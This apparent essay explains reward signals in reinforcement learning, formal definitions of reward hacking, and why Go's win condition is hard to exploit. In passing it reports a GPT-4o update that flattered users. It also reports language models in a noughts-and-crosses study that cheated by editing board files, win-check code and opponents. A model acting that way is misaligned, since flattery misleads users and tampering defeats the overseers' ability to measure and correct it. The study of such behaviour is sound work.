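# Fixed rules as reward signals: why a win condition such as Go's resists exploitation

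## Rewards and the judges that give them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and receives a number for it, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm has access only to the reward, not to what the designer intended, so the outcome of training depends heavily on the judge that assigns the reward. The judge can be a rule, a program, another trained model or a person.

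*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The judge was simply the rules of Go, which determined the result of each finished game, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program used no human games or expert ratings. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

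In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Its training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that this reward and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Trials with a small number of users before the launch had looked good, perhaps because they also measured what users liked.

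A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is its whole purpose. A chatbot is rewarded for pleasing people as a stand-in for helping them, so it can collect more reward without helping more. This section covers why the Go judge is so much harder to exploit and how many other judges share the property that makes it so. The answer determines whether a system can keep improving by training on tasks and answers it generates itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with its own games.

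### The training loop

Researchers call the system in training the policy because the algorithm treats it as a rule for choosing actions or writing responses. In each round, the policy produces outputs, the judge returns a reward for each, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the well-rewarded outputs more probable and the others less so. The next round repeats this with the changed policy. By the thousandth round, the judge is scoring outputs from a policy shaped by its earlier rewards, and these outputs may look quite different from the ones people tested the judge on.

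In AlphaGo Zero, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. A search through possible continuations uses both to find stronger moves than the network would pick alone. When a game ends with result z, training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The search relies on the network's own estimates during the game, but the rules determine z, so training corrects those estimates using real results.

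Language models often learn from a comparison within a group instead. For each question, the policy writes several responses and the judge scores them all. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then works out how far each response stands above or below its group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the formula as

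A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where G is the number of responses, r_i is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A_i is the "advantage" of the response. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

If four answers to a maths problem receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer earns a reward of 1, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. That answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy.

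If the second of the two accepted answers was in fact wrong and the judge let it through, it still gets +1, and the update strengthens it as much as the right one. The effect is worse when the problem is too hard for the policy and all four answers are wrong. If the judge mistakenly accepts one of them, that answer earns +1.73 as the lone success, compared with +1 for each accepted answer in the easier group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such judges, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

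The algorithm limits how much the policy can change in two ways. It clips each update so that no single batch of answers can move the policy very far, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Neither limit involves checking whether an answer is right. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 models, also set the drift penalty low and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million judged answers, so even a rare flaw in a judge had a fair chance of turning up.

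### What each judge compares an output with

Gupta and Joshi classify verifiers, the judges that check whether a response is correct, by what they compare the response with. The same criterion works for all judges and is more informative than the usual division into "objective" and "subjective".

In a game, the reward comes from comparing the final position with the rules, without an answer key or a model game to match. The method carries over to other games with almost no change. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with rewards of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

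An answer checker compares the final answer in a response with a reference answer supplied in advance. The program has to find the final answer in the text, put it into a standard form, and test whether it equals the reference by matching characters, allowing a small numerical difference, or using algebra. DeepSeek made the answer easier to find by requiring the model to put it in a marked box. Such a checker does not evaluate the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

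When the output is a program, the judge can run it. Unit tests run the program on a list of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected results. The interpreter can also supply the correct answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a small program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input. The model must then work out the result without running the code. No person has to write an answer key, though a person still chose to reward predicting the behaviour of programs.

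A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical proof written in a formal language and checks that its steps follow the rules of a logic and that its conclusion matches the formal statement to be proved. It does not check whether that statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

A learned judge is a trained model with no fixed rule to apply. One common type, the reward model, is trained on earlier verdicts, usually pairs of responses with a note of which is better, and learns to predict such verdicts for new responses. In effect, it compares an output with the patterns it found in those examples. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. Another of its language models supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times, with the order of the responses assigned at random. DeepSeek averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear gap. The reward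 was meant to capture human preference, but it came from one model trained to imitate another's verdicts. Developers also use language models as judges directly, giving them a written list of criteria or a reference answer to compare against. A model that checks correctness this way is called a model-based verifier, and it is a learned judge even when the question has one exact answer.

Human graders judge an output by what they know, what they expected and what they like, and nobody records how much each of these counted. A user who clicks thumbs-up may mean that the answer was true or only that it was pleasant. Since people cannot read millions of responses, developers generally train a reward model to predict human verdicts and use its predictions to train the policy. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors can come from both the person's verdict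 and the model's prediction of it.

Commercial training combines these judges. The training of DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, used rule-based rewards for reasoning, learned rewards for general requests and a small reward for keeping to one language. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities it tries to reward. The weight given to each reward then matters as much as the choice of judges, and poorly chosen weights seem to have been partly responsible for the GPT-4o episode.

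### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training against checkable answers. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function v(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a fixed reward if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* describes the method as a simplification of earlier work. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, some with mathematical answers and some with explicit constraints that a program could check.

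The first results in *Tulu 3* were modest. The smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the larger model stayed at 93.5%. *Tulu 3* also reports a problem that later enthusiasts tended to overlook. When the developers loosened the penalty on drift, the model usually moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests fell. The fall in other skills shows that a model can be over-trained even with a programmatic reward, though it doesn't show that the model had fooled the maths checker.

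DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1*, a preprint released in January 2025. The version by Guo and colleagues followed in *Nature* that September. In this training, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning and rewarded only correct final answers and the use of a required layout. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this part of the training because it had found them open to exploitation.

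Definitions of RLVR differ. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) requires deterministic rewards that a program can check. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) requires only automatically checkable signals in place of models of human preference, and Gupta and Joshi also include model-based verifiers. The broad usage has mostly prevailed, so RLVR now means training in which a verifier, usually a program, supplies the reward. "Verifiable" therefore means only that some check exists, whatever its quality.

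Many people nonetheless took the promise as given. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that December that RLVR trains against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", and he credited this with allowing much longer training runs. Gupta and Joshi found the same belief in the research literature, including an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which presents the method as all but ending reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is partly right, because flattery and a confident tone don't affect a program that compares two numbers, and the program has no learned weaknesses for a policy to discover. But an objective reward function isn't necessarily non-gameable. A checker that matches characters is objective, yet it will reject 0.5 from any model whenever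 the reference says 1/2.

### False positives and false negatives

The terms for such mistakes, false positive and false negative, come from medical and statistical testing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define them using two verifiers. V is the one used in training, and V* is a hypothetical verifier that always gives the correct reward but is usually too expensive to run or impossible to build. A false positive is a wrong output that V accepts and V* would reject, such as a faulty program that passes a set of unit tests. A false negative is a right output that V rejects and V* would accept, such as the 0.5 that the checker turns down.

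Both definitions depend on what the designer wanted from V*. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct answer. The same checker can therefore be faultless for one purpose and unreliable for another.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, not the share of rewards that go to wrong outputs. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and every right one. If the policy gets half its answers right, fewer than 5% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the problems are so hard that only 2 answers in 100 are right, the checker accepts on average about 5 of the other 98, and roughly seven rewards in ten go to wrong answers.

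## What it means to game a reward

A false positive is a mistake about one output, and a judge can make many of them without ruining the training. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in twenty at random still gives more reward, on average, to a policy that gets more answers right. Training moves the system in the wrong direction when the mistakes give a worse policy more reward than a better one. Formal definitions of reward hacking therefore compare whole policies.

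### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They rank policies by expected return, the total reward that a policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A true reward and a proxy reward are "hackable" if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

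J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J stands for expected return. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a rise in the proxy return can never bring a fall in the true return, whatever path the training takes.

Suppose a system can give three kinds of answer to a maths question. A is wrong, B is right with no working, and C is right with sound working. The designer values these at 0, 1 and 2. For now, the system's only policies are to always give A, always give B or always give C. One judge checks only the final answer, while another also favours brevity.

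| Policy | True return | Proxy return, answer check | Proxy return, brevity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the answer check, moving from A to B or C raises both the true return and the proxy. Moving from B to C raises the true return and leaves the proxy at 1. These rewards are unhackable because a tie does not count as a reversal. Under the brevity bonus, moving from C to B raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. This one reversal makes the rewards hackable, even though the wrong answer has the lowest return under both.

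Small changes in rewards can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. If it ignores the bedroom too, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it less. A proxy that rewards every room equally is unhackable if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because two rooms worth 2.5 together then get more proxy reward than one room worth 3. Roughly, a designer can leave details out of a proxy if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

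### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Policies in machine learning usually give probabilities rather than fixed choices, and this makes the answer check hackable after all. Take a policy that answers A a quarter of the time, B a quarter and C half the time. Its true return is 1.25 and its proxy return is 0.75. Switching to always answering B raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

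This is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set gets the same return, and they call two rewards equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. A set of policies contains an open set if, roughly, it includes some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. They prove that on such a set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. A proxy that ranks those policies even slightly differently from a non-trivial true reward is therefore either trivial or hackable.

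The reason is geometrical. Expected return can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F^π(s, a) is how often the policy π does so, with later visits counting for less. The rewards are fixed weights, so the return is a linear function of the visit frequencies. In the example the frequencies are just the probabilities of the three answers. The true return is p_B + 2p_C and the answer check pays p_B + p_C. Now shift one unit of probability from A to B and two units from C to B. The proxy return gains 1 and the true return loses 1. The shift is possible, on a small enough scale, from any policy that still gives A and C some probability.

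The same thing happens with any number of situations and actions. A linear function rises most steeply in one direction, which is the same everywhere. Let u and w be arrows of length one that point in this direction for the true return and the proxy return, with an angle θ between them. A step along w − u changes the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless the arrows coincide, the proxy return therefore rises and the true return falls. An open set ensures there is room for the step. Because probabilities must add up to one, only the part of each arrow that lies along possible changes matters. If the arrows coincide, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

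Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when bad policies are left out, because the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return contains an open set. The same is true of the set of almost deterministic policies.

A proxy can more easily be unhackable over a finite set of policies, as the three pure policies showed. The original paper stated that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward exists for any finite set in which at least two policies differ in their visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a study of errors in learned models of an environment, found that the proof also needs the policies' visit frequencies not to all lie on a single line.

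If policy B is a coin toss between A and C, the three policies lie on a line, and every reward, being linear, must give B a return exactly halfway between the other two. A proxy with returns 0, 1, 1 is then impossible. Any proxy must keep the order of the three policies, reverse it, or make all three equal. When policies don't lie on a line, rewards can order them in more ways, and the proof uses this by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite. At some point a first pair of policies must swap places, and just before they swap they tie. The reward at that point ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no pair. The added condition makes it possible to choose a route on which the policies do not all tie at once.

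Neural networks fit neither case exactly. Their probabilities vary continuously, so the set of policies is infinite. But a language model has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are texts it might have to answer, so its policies need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets without one, and only one of them allows an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every imperfect judge of a language model is hackable, but it gives designers little reason to count on an exception.

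### How much hackability proves

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with low proxy return and high true return counts against the proxy as much as the reverse. They point out that a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this is no cause for worry because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores the size of the loss. They suggest counting a conflict between the rewards only when the true return falls by more than some amount ε, or weighting conflicts by how likely they are to arise during training.

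Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that we cannot infer from the hackability of a pair of rewards whether the trained policy is harmful, or even worse than no policy at all. A hackable proxy may still produce a good system. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice by taking some care. Later evidence is less reassuring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models take undesired actions that score highly, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of open-source models.

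### Hacking measured against a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) object that, under the definition of hackability, every proxy is hackable except a rescaled copy of the true reward, which no one can achieve. The objection is fair for the full set of probabilistic policies, but not for finite sets. They also think a definition should exclude absurd proxies. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward will lower the true return, but it seems odd to say that the system hacked anything.

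Their alternative starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy.

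In one test, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed, which in ordinary driving goes with shorter journeys. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic flowing freely, and the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

The maths example shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose a weak base policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, for a true return of 0.75, while a strong one is the mixture from before, with a true return of 1.25. The brevity bonus has a correlation with the true reward of about 0.64 under the weak policy and 0.43 under the strong one, so it is a legitimate proxy in both cases. Full training on the bonus leads to always answering B, for a true return of 1. This improves on the weak policy, but it is hacking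 if training started from the strong one, because the true return falls from 1.25.

| Judge | Skalse and colleagues, three pure policies | Skalse and colleagues, all mixtures | Laidlaw and colleagues, weak base | Laidlaw and colleagues, strong base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | unhackable | hackable | not hackable | hackable |
| Brevity bonus | hackable | hackable | not hackable | hackable |

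The answer check is hackable from the strong base because B and C tie for the highest proxy return, and B falls short of 1.25. Training might end at C instead, but the reward gives C no advantage over B.

Marklund and colleagues criticize this dependence on the base policy, which the analyst is free to choose. Falling below a very good base policy need not be bad in any ordinary sense, and a single threshold does not separate a slight shortfall from a disaster. Both criticisms seem right when applied to the example, where the same trained policy is a success or a failure depending on the policy it started from. Still, developers with a working system want to know whether further training will make it worse, and they can't tell that from hackability alone.

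The correlation definition also leads to a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows fastest where the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. An action that makes up 1% of the old behaviour and 50% of the new adds 25 on its own.

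In the earlier example of the strong base policy and the brevity bonus, suppose training on the proxy replaces the wrong answers with bare right ones and then stops. The policy then answers B half the time and C half the time. The formula guarantees a true return of at least 1.38, and the actual return is 1.5, up from 1.25 at the start. If training continues until the policy always answers B, the guarantee drops to 0.95 and the actual return to 1, both below the starting return.

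Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by subtracting a penalty based on χ². In the traffic test, the resulting policy scored −1,150 on the true reward, better than the base policy and not far from the −930 achieved by training on the true reward itself. However, these results are for whichever penalty strength they tried scored best on the true reward, which a developer in the real world would not have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition but trains against a set of rewards that meet the correlation requirement, so that the policy depends less on the faults of any single proxy.

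### Bad criteria, altered judges and weak opponents

People use "gaming" for at least three things, which call for different remedies. The most familiar is satisfying a badly written criterion. Skalse and colleagues cite the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The scoring program worked as written, but its makers had rewarded the wrong thing.

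A system can also interfere with the process that computes its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this "reward tampering" and distinguishes it from "reward gaming", which exploits a flaw in the reward itself. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played noughts and crosses against a program that played perfectly, and they could edit the game's files. When they cheated, they most often rewrote the file that held the board, for instance by removing the opponent's pieces. Some tried to change the function that checks for a win. The rules of noughts and crosses were not at fault, so preventing this cheating required protecting the files rather than rewording the win condition.

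The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle rule it out if the description of each situation included the state of the judge. This would turn a security problem into one of writing the right criterion, but in practice it is usually easier to protect the file from changes.

Exploiting an opponent's weakness differs from both. Suppose a Go program discovers that its opponent misreads a certain kind of position, and uses legal moves to steer every game towards it. The judge correctly records each win. If the designer wanted victories over this opponent, this isn't hacking under either definition. If the designer wanted a program that plays well against everyone, then beating this opponent is only a proxy, and a policy that gives up general strength for the trick fits the definition of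 Skalse and colleagues. The fault then lies in the choice of opponent, and the remedy is to train against better or more varied ones. Some models in *Winning at All Cost* tried to replace the opponent's code with a weaker program, which counts as tampering because it changes the opponent instead of beating it by legal moves.

### Two ways for a judge to be safe

These results leave two ways for a judge to withstand training, apart from giving a constant reward, from which a policy learns nothing. The judge may rank all policies as the true reward does because it is the goal, as the win condition is for a Go program whose purpose is to win. Or it may differ from the goal only where training never reaches. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that developers using an imperfect proxy have to limit either the set of possible policies or the optimization.

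If a reward is unhackable only because the set of policies is limited, that protection lasts only while the limits hold. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, corrected flawed rewards by collecting preferences between the behaviour of the trained policy and that of a reference policy. Under strong assumptions, including preferences without errors, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired reward is unhackable on the set containing just those two policies, which means only that the trained policy is no worse than the reference. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a repaired reward that had worked well gave worse results when they trained a new policy on it for much longer than they had during the repair.

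The drift penalty in language-model training is the same kind of limit, since it discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy. Renewing that copy, as DeepSeek did, loosens the limit. A bound like that of Laidlaw and colleagues then covers only the distance from the latest copy, and the proxy has to correlate with the true reward under each new copy. If the reward rule defines the goal itself, training needs no limit on how far the policy moves, as long as the policy cannot edit the rule.

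## Why Go's win condition leaves no gap between reward and goal

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Each tries to control more of the board than the other. China, Japan and Korea have their own official rules, but AlphaGo Zero trained on a shorter set by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, published on the web page *The game of Go*. Taylor describes the core rules there as exactly what a computer or a game theorist needs to know.

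### The Tromp–Taylor rules

Every point on the grid is black, white or empty, and its neighbours are the points directly above, below or beside it. A point "reaches" another colour if a path of neighbouring points of its own colour leads from it to a point of that other colour. For example, a black stone reaches empty if it, or any black stone connected to it, has an empty neighbour.

Black moves first on an empty board. At each turn a player either passes or places one stone on an empty point. Any opposing stones that no longer reach an empty point are then captured and come off the board. After that, any of the player's own stones that don't reach an empty point come off too. A move may not recreate any earlier arrangement of the whole board, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

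The game ends after two passes in a row. A player's score is the number of that player's stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only that player's colour. The higher score wins. Because Black has the advantage of moving first, players often add a fixed bonus, the komi, to White's score. A fractional komi such as 7.5 makes ties impossible.

Suppose that on a 5×5 board without komi, Black stones fill column 3, White stones fill column 4, and the rest is empty. The ten empty points in columns 1 and 2 reach only Black, and the five in column 5 reach only White. Black wins 15 to 10.

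With one White stone added in a corner of column 1, the nine empty points left in columns 1 and 2 reach both Black and White, so they count for neither player. If both players then pass, White wins 11 to 5.

An experienced player would call the corner stone dead, because Black moves next and can capture it whatever White does. If White ignores the threat, Black captures the stone by playing on its two empty neighbours. If White extends along the edge, Black follows in column 2 until White's line has no empty neighbour left. Either way, Black ends up with all of columns 1 to 3.

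| Position when both players pass | Black | White | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full columns | 5 stones + 10 empty = 15 | 5 stones + 5 empty = 10 | 0 |
| White stone added in the corner | 5 stones + 0 empty = 5 | 6 stones + 5 empty = 11 | 9 |
| Corner stone captured in two moves | 7 stones + 8 empty = 15 | 5 stones + 5 empty = 10 | 0 |

The two moves cost Black nothing, since each new stone occupies a point that counts for Black anyway.

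### How people end a game

People rarely play out captures like this. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, described the usual procedure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One player suggests the game is over, the other agrees, and they settle which stones belong to whom. If they can't agree, they keep playing. In the example, they would remove the corner stone and count 15 to 10. This saves a lot of time, but the result depends on the players' judgement. Two beginners could agree on a count that further play would have overturned.

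*The game of Go* allows the same shortcut. After two passes, the players may agree on which points to empty, and four passes in a row end the game as it stands. A program that starts from random moves can't yet judge which points to empty. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring because Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. However, they scored all their test matches under Chinese rules.

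### Four conditions

The argument that Go's win condition resists exploitation has four premises:

1. The rule defines the goal. Winning at Go means having the higher score under the rules, so a program whose purpose is to win has no further standard to meet.
2. The rule gives exactly one verdict for every finished game.
3. The rule does not change with the player.
4. A player can affect the verdict only through legal moves.

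If all of these hold, the proxy return equals the true return for every policy, so the reward is unhackable however long the program trains. The program can get more reward only by winning more games against the opponents it meets.

**The rule defines the goal.** The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. The rules of chess are constitutive because nothing would count as checkmate without them, whereas people could drive without a speed limit. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". The last two Tromp–Taylor rules fit this form, since having the higher score after two passes counts as winning. No further fact determines who won, so the score cannot pick out the wrong winner. In *The game of Go*, Taylor similarly treats rules on clocks,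 physical disturbances and unfair advice as rules about playing the game, not rules of the game.

Go's rules define winning, but the designer of a Go program may want more than wins. A program that is certain to win gets the same reward whether it wins by half a point or by fifty, and some people find the resulting play slack. For a designer who wants lively endgames or a patient partner for beginners, the win condition is only a proxy.

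The 5×5 example raises a more awkward objection, because most people who saw the position with the corner stone would say that Black had won, while the formal score gives the game to White. If Tromp–Taylor Go is treated as a game of its own, passing before capturing the stone is a blunder. But DeepMind wanted a program that could win at Go as people play it, so the Tromp–Taylor score was strictly speaking a proxy for its goal.

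It was a very good one because the two scores differ only when play stops too early, and the player who would lose by this can keep playing. Once Black has captured the stone, both scores give the same winner. Training also encourages Black to capture it, because passing too soon earns Black a reward of −1. If White places a hopeless stone and then passes, White can profit only if Black passes too. This trick later worked against the open-source Go program KataGo.

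This defence relies on counting stones as well as empty points. Under territory scoring, which the Japanese rules use, a player counts surrounded empty points and captured stones but not the stones on the board. Black would then lose a point of territory for each unanswered move needed to remove the corner stone, so the judge would need a way to decide which stones are dead without making players play out every capture.

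Every finished game of Go has only one possible result, because the score comes from counting stones and tracing paths between points. Play also can't go on forever. A 19×19 board has at most 3^361 arrangements, roughly 10^172, and none may occur twice, so the players would eventually run out of legal placements and have to pass. Taylor points out that the Japanese rule on repetition lacks this guarantee, since long cycles can leave a game without a result.

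The limit is far too high to be practical, so AlphaGo Zero stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored it as it stood. In chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues declared overlong games drawn. These cut-offs come from the training program rather than the rules of the game. In chess, the cut-off gives a player in a lost position a small incentive to stall, since a draw is worth 0 and a loss −1. The maximum length was based on typical games, so stalling presumably had little effect.

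A Go position has the same score whether a beginner or a champion produced it, whereas a human grader may mark the same answer differently after learning who wrote it. Apart from komi, the scoring also treats both colours the same, which let AlphaGo Zero always present the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

People can still change the rule between training runs. KataGo has a formal ruleset for games between programs that closely approximates Japanese rules. Its developers corrected this ruleset around the start of 2021 because it differed from Japanese rules in one unusual kind of position. They warn that networks trained before the correction may misjudge such positions even with the new software. Those networks learned the earlier version, including its mistake. The condition therefore requires that the rule stay fixed while the policy trains, and a developer who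 changes it later may have to retrain.

**Only legal moves affect the result.** At each turn, AlphaGo Zero chooses among 362 options, the 361 points and a pass. AlphaZero, its successor for several games, sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. None of the options gives direct access to the memory that holds the board or the code that counts the score. The software around the game imposes this limit, and the rules of Go don't guarantee it. The language models in *Winning at All Cost* played a game with equally exact rules, but they could edit its files and used that access to affect the result.

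The software also has to apply the rules correctly. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who helped replicate AlphaGo Zero, describes "countless bugs" in areas including the scoring of unusual endgames. Jang mentions having had a scoring bug too, in positions where one side has surrounded the other's stones. Until someone fixes such a bug, the program trains on the game the code defines, which may differ slightly from Go. Even so, a short rule is comparatively easy to test, since anyone can work out the 15 to 10 score by hand and check that the program gets the same result.

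### How the result trains the network

AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's move probabilities p and its estimate v of the result. Both are nearly useless early in training because the network's parameters start out random.

For each move a in a position s, the search keeps three numbers: the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions found beyond that move. Each simulation starts from the current board and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

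Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

where k is a constant and the total covers all moves from that position. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this value in the average for every move along the path. The second term of the formula directs the search towards moves it has hardly tried.

Suppose the total is 100 visits and k is 1. Move A has an average value of 0.30, a probability of 0.5 and 79 visits, giving it a score of about 0.36. Move B has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.2 and 4 visits, giving it a higher score of 0.50, so the next simulation tries B. If B is poor, its average stays low and its bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search returns to A.

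During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits each move received in these simulations gave a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picked moves at random in proportion to these shares so that it would see varied positions. After that, it always played the most visited move.

After the game, the result z is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Silver and colleagues train the network to reduce

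l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the estimate. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it pushes the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third penalizes large parameters θ to keep the network from fitting noise in the data, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

If the network estimates v = 0.8 for a position and the player goes on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24. An estimate of −0.5 would have cost 0.25. When a fraction w of the games from similar positions end in wins, the average error is

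w(1 − v)² + (1 − w)(1 + v)²

which is smallest at v = 2w − 1. A player who wins 60% of these games should therefore have an estimate of 0.2. Overestimating its chances gains the network nothing, because v has no influence on how the rules count the board, and a higher v only makes the error larger. With a learned reward model the output of a network is itself the reward, so an overestimate pays off.

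The search probabilities π do depend on v, so errors in the estimates can distort the search and, through it, the network's training. Real results correct these errors only indirectly, when they lead to lost games. Jang explains that the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol checked the estimates more directly, by averaging the network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end from the same position. AlphaGo Zero and Jang's own version did not use these extra games. Training on finished games was evidently enough to keep the estimates sound in the positions that mattered.

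AlphaGo Zero's reward did depend on learned judgement in one respect. To save computing time, the program resigned when its search put its chance of winning below a threshold, and z then came from the resignation instead of a count of the board. If the estimate was wrong, the program could give up a won position and record it as a loss, which would reinforce the mistake. To measure how often this happened, Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of games and had the program play them to the end under the rules. They set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

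Real game results also determined which network produced the training games. Each new candidate played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only after winning more than 55%. An equally strong candidate would win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the threshold of 220 wins was two standard deviations above that average. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

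### Results from 2017

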